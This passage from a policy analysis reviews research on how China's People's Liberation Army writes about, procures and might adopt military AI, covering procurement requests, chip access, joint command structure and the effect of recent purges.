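Wang and colleagues provide a useful check because they used different material. They reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in newspapers, along with senior officers' public statements. Like Takagi, they found PLA authors hoping for faster decisions and cooperating swarms. Their organizing idea is the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Officers from an air defense brigade, for example, proposed a system in which commanders would post a list of targets and software would assign each one to the most suitable weapon. Logistics was also prominent, especially in official media, though studies of weapons far outnumbered those of supply.

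The technical worries also match. PLA researchers reported a shortage of real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat, and suggested using simulated data to fill the gap. They worried about hidden backdoors and AI that invents facts. Two of them wrote that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it.

The two studies differ on escalation. Takagi reports fears of accidental first strikes and runaway crises, while Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or to AI acting beyond human control. Much of the difference probably comes from their sources. The 16 journals RAND reviewed have titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and engineers writing about guidance algorithms have no particular reason to discuss how wars start. Essays on military theory are more likely to address the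 subject.

Some writers did raise risks during the period RAND studied. In January 2025, Rong and Hu warned that AI could make striking first the best form of defense and that people could lose control of AI. Wang and colleagues themselves quote researchers who feared that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military intervention, though those researchers attributed this danger to a "hegemonic country", evidently the United States.

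Older surveys also suggest the worry was once common. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. The experts expected AI to undermine strategic stability, most often by raising the risk of miscalculation or escalation and by making retaliation harder. They were especially afraid of American systems, whose abilities they tended to exaggerate. In another survey, reported by Lawfare, the vast majority of the Chinese scholars were concerned about AI and escalation, and most of the scholars had ties to the PLA or the defense industry. CSET set out to study strategic stability, so it was more likely than RAND to find such fears.

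PLA authors may also have lost interest in the subject or been told to avoid it. The translator of Rong and Hu's essay found no visible follow-up and thinks that PLA writing turned to practical matters in 2025 and 2026, such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Wang and colleagues cannot explain the gap they found, but they suggest that PLA researchers may not appreciate the risks, may leave them to civilian experts, or may discuss them only in classified journals.

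## How far adoption lags behind the writing

PLA officers can publish predictions about AI long before any unit has the software, so it helps to sort evidence of adoption into four grades. The weakest is published ambition, such as speeches, textbooks and theory articles. A procurement notice is stronger, because someone in the PLA has written down a requirement and offered money to meet it. A fielded system, which ordinary units have and can run, is stronger still. The strongest evidence is use in exercises or operations.

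The white paper, the strategy textbook and the articles that Takagi counted are all statements of ambition. The television report of one operator controlling more than 200 drones is harder to classify, but university scientists were testing the drones, so the report shows a prototype and is no stronger evidence of adoption than a procurement notice.

Evidence in the top two grades is scarce. Nouwens, who studies Chinese defense policy at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, writes in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI because they lack systematic and reliable information.

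### What the PLA has asked to buy

CSET's procurement research is the strongest evidence that adoption is under way. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the documents, then read a large subset themselves.

The PLA's requests were often specific. It wanted software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles, and a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. It also sought tools to recognize submarines from sonar data and to predict social unrest from news and social media. The requests included all four uses that Takagi counted in *PLA Daily* (decisionmaking, unmanned systems, cognitive operations and situational awareness), so the theorists were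 writing about things that parts of the PLA were trying to buy.

The purchases were mostly small. Many contracts allowed only three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think that many of the purchases were trials and that the PLA had low expectations for them. The PLA probably published the requests to reach commercial firms outside the traditional defense industry, but many required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups.

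The figure of 9,000 includes requests for data collection, virtual reality and smart manufacturing, so it is not a count of AI systems. In some of the space requests, the researchers could not tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the quotations. Probasco and colleagues also say that the requests do not show whether the PLA got working systems or adopted them.

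Signed contracts are slightly better evidence of adoption than requests. An earlier study by CSET examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records published in 2020. Comparing that figure with the 9,000 requests would not show how much military AI has grown, because the 343 are equipment contracts from one year and the requests cover all sorts of goods and services over two. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, found that the PLA's AI suppliers had become more diverse, but this does not show whether units are using what they bought.

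*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a CSET article for *Foreign Affairs* by the *Wish List* team, goes further and says that the PLA "is delivering". Its first example is drone swarms, which it describes as still in development. Two of its other claims would be stronger evidence of adoption. It says that Beijing has already deployed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, though it does not say that AI processes the data they collect. It also says that officers and soldiers use AI to simulate battlefields and model an opponent's behavior. That would count as use in training, but the article names no unit or exercise.

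Outside training, propaganda is the clearest candidate for a use of AI in operations. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Beijing is using generative AI in influence campaigns against Taiwan, but do not say that the PLA runs them.

### Chips and models

China's access to computing power will affect how many of these experiments can grow. Lynch, Mankoff and Saunders, in *Mid-Decade Great Power Geostrategic Dynamics*, a chapter of INSS's *Strategic Assessment 2025*, found that the effect of U.S. chip controls was still unclear at the end of 2024. Saunders is on the China center's staff, and the chapter does address AI, but only as one use for advanced chips. The controls seemed to have hurt China's chip industry by cutting off equipment for next-generation production. China had responded with more domestic investment and more commercial espionage. The policy also depended on the Netherlands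 and Japan, which make advanced chip-printing machines, and Washington imposed stiff tariffs on both in early 2025.

The PLA still wants American hardware. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and for language models trained on U.S. chips, including DeepSeek's. They conclude that looser export controls would make it easier for the PLA to build and deploy military AI. CSET made the argument again in April in *The National Security Case for Limiting China’s Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026). The requests are good evidence of demand, but they do not show how many chips the PLA received.

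Models are less of an obstacle, because Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release capable ones whose weights anyone can download. A PLA software team can start from these, but it still needs chips to run them on a large scale and military data to adapt them.

### Command in a war over Taiwan

Researchers at the center have written much more about whether PLA headquarters can run a modern war. Wuthnow's chapter in *Crossing the Strait* (2022), which he edited with Grossman and colleagues, examines who would command a campaign against Taiwan. He does not discuss AI, so any bearing the chapter has on AI is an inference.

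Wuthnow finds progress in joint command. Before the reforms of 2015–2016, the regional headquarters opposite Taiwan had no peacetime authority over naval and air forces, and the PLA would have had to improvise a joint command as war approached. The Eastern Theater Command, which replaced it, trains in peacetime with many of the forces it would lead in war. By 2019, four of its five deputy commanders came from the navy and air force, whereas only two of the old headquarters' five deputies in 2014 came from outside the ground forces.

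The PLA's habits as a party army are harder to reform. A commander shares authority with a political commissar and a party committee. If a decision looks risky, he may pass it up to the Central Military Commission to avoid blame, or the commission may take over the decision. He also does not directly control some forces he would need, such as airborne troops and cyber units. The PLA does not require officers to rotate through joint posts, and no one now serving has carried out a blockade or landing of the kind it plans against Taiwan.

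Wuthnow (2020), in *System Overload*, had already asked whether the PLA could handle another crisis while fighting over Taiwan. He considered its command structure agile within a single theater but convoluted across several. He also listed "overreliance on information technology" among its weaknesses, which is the closest his introduction comes to discussing AI. A headquarters that depended on AI for its plans would presumably make that weakness worse.

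Wuthnow's other recent work adds little about AI. In *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* (2022), he noted that several months into the war, PLA officers had published almost nothing on what it meant for their own forces. He thought many of the likely lessons, such as those on information dominance and logistics, would confirm what the PLA was already trying to do. AI is not among the paper's key points. INSS's announcement of his 2026 chapter on the high command in a protracted war does not mention AI, and neither do its 2025 notices for Saunders and Wuthnow's book, *China's Quest for Military Supremacy*.

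One article on the INSS site connects PLA organization to AI, but neither of its authors came from the China center. In *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation*, Nelson and Epstein (2023) studied a force the PLA created in 2016 to bring together its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units. Nelson was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, which published the article, and Epstein worked at NDU's center on weapons of mass destruction. They wrote that the force appeared to be at the forefront of the PLA's efforts to modernize around technologies like AI, though they acknowledged that its precise purpose was not well understood.

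By June 2024, as CSET reported, the PLA had split the Strategic Support Force into an Information Support Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Aerospace Force. The AI work may well have continued under new names, but the original force lasted only about eight years, and its mandate to innovate was only a published ambition. Wuthnow cites reports that its units joined a landing exercise in August 2020, which is evidence of joint training but not of AI use.

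### What a "command brain" would need

According to Nouwens, PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next major development after unmanned systems, though a distant one. It would eventually take the form of a "command brain", a system that takes in reports from across the force and proposes what to do next.

Suppose the Eastern Theater Command is blockading Taiwan and a sonar array picks up what may be an American submarine. The command brain would have to identify the sound, find ships and aircraft that could respond, and recommend which to pull from the blockade.

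An AI system needs data on similar submarines to identify one. The *Foreign Affairs* article points out that such military data, like the electromagnetic signatures of radars, are not readily available on the internet and that the PLA lacks much of what it needs. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, which draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found experts worried about the PLA's data collection, data management and sensor quality. Nouwens describes simulation as a partial remedy, since it could both train inexperienced troops and generate data for the command brain. But a simulated American submarine can only behave as its Chinese designers imagine. Wuthnow's chapter does not assess the PLA's data, so the evidence for this weakness comes from outside the center.

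The sighting must also travel over a network linking the theater's joint operations center in Nanjing, its naval headquarters in Ningbo, its army headquarters in Fuzhou, the missile base in Huangshan and the logistics center in Wuxi. Beijing will want the same information. Wuthnow notes that the PLA has built redundant communications, but he doubts that it would cope as well as U.S. forces if an enemy cut the links, because American commanders are more used to acting on their own. The PLA is evidently aware of the problem, since its procurement requests include algorithms to resist jamming and tools for moving data between networks.

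Someone in Nanjing then has to judge whether the software's recommendation makes sense. The center's work is most discouraging about this step. Wuthnow found that the PLA did not require joint education for commanders until they reached corps level, and that few officers moved between the national and theater headquarters. An officer who has never worked with the missile force will struggle to spot a bad recommendation about missiles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly to make up for weak officers, but those officers would have to check its recommendations.

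A sound recommendation saves time only if the commander can act on it. An attack on an American submarine could widen the war, and Wuthnow expects political officers to watch for damage to the party's interests. He thinks the outcome would depend partly on the personalities involved. If the commander wanted protection from blame and consulted his party committee, he might wait hours to act on a plan that the machine had produced in seconds.

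Nouwens suggests that outsiders could track civilian decision-making software in China as a proxy for military progress. That would help show whether the algorithms work, but it would reveal much less about whether the PLA has the data they need or whether a theater commander is allowed to act on their advice.

### Whether distrust of officers slows AI or makes it attractive

The investigation Beijing announced in January 2026 covered Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department, as well as Zhang Youxia. Liu's department manages the national joint operations center, so his removal affected the top of the command system that Wuthnow had described. INSS calls the two removals the peak, "if not the end", of a purge that began in mid-2023 and has removed dozens of senior officers. The analyses it lists are mainly about the risk of war, and their summaries do not mention AI. One, published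 in February, argues that the purges will make Xi wary of invading Taiwan, and another examines whether they increase the danger.

Nouwens suggests that if corruption persists in the high ranks, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass potentially disloyal officers. Probasco and colleagues give a related reason for the PLA's interest, a lack of trust in its officers' decision-making skills.

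AI is a better answer to officers' lack of skill than to their disloyalty. Good software may help a loyal but mediocre planner produce a better plan, but a disloyal general can ignore it or feed it false reports. Xi would also have to trust whoever built and maintained the software.

Distrust could also slow adoption. A leader who suspects his generals has good reason to keep decisions in Beijing, and Wuthnow found that the PLA was centralizing control well before Zhang and Liu fell from power. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may want written approval before they act on a machine's advice. Some might prefer to follow the machine and blame it later, which would speed up decisions without improving them.

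Distrust probably makes AI command tools more attractive to buy but harder to use well. It favors software that gives Beijing a closer view of the battlefield over software that lets a theater commander act faster. The purge cannot be the original motive for these tools, because the government's 2017 AI plan already called for AI to support command and decision-making.

The PLA has also asked for AI tools that monitor people directly. One request in CSET's collection was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, and another was for risk scores based on the dangerous websites that "personnel" had registered on. Probasco and colleagues could not establish whether the targets were the PLA's own members.
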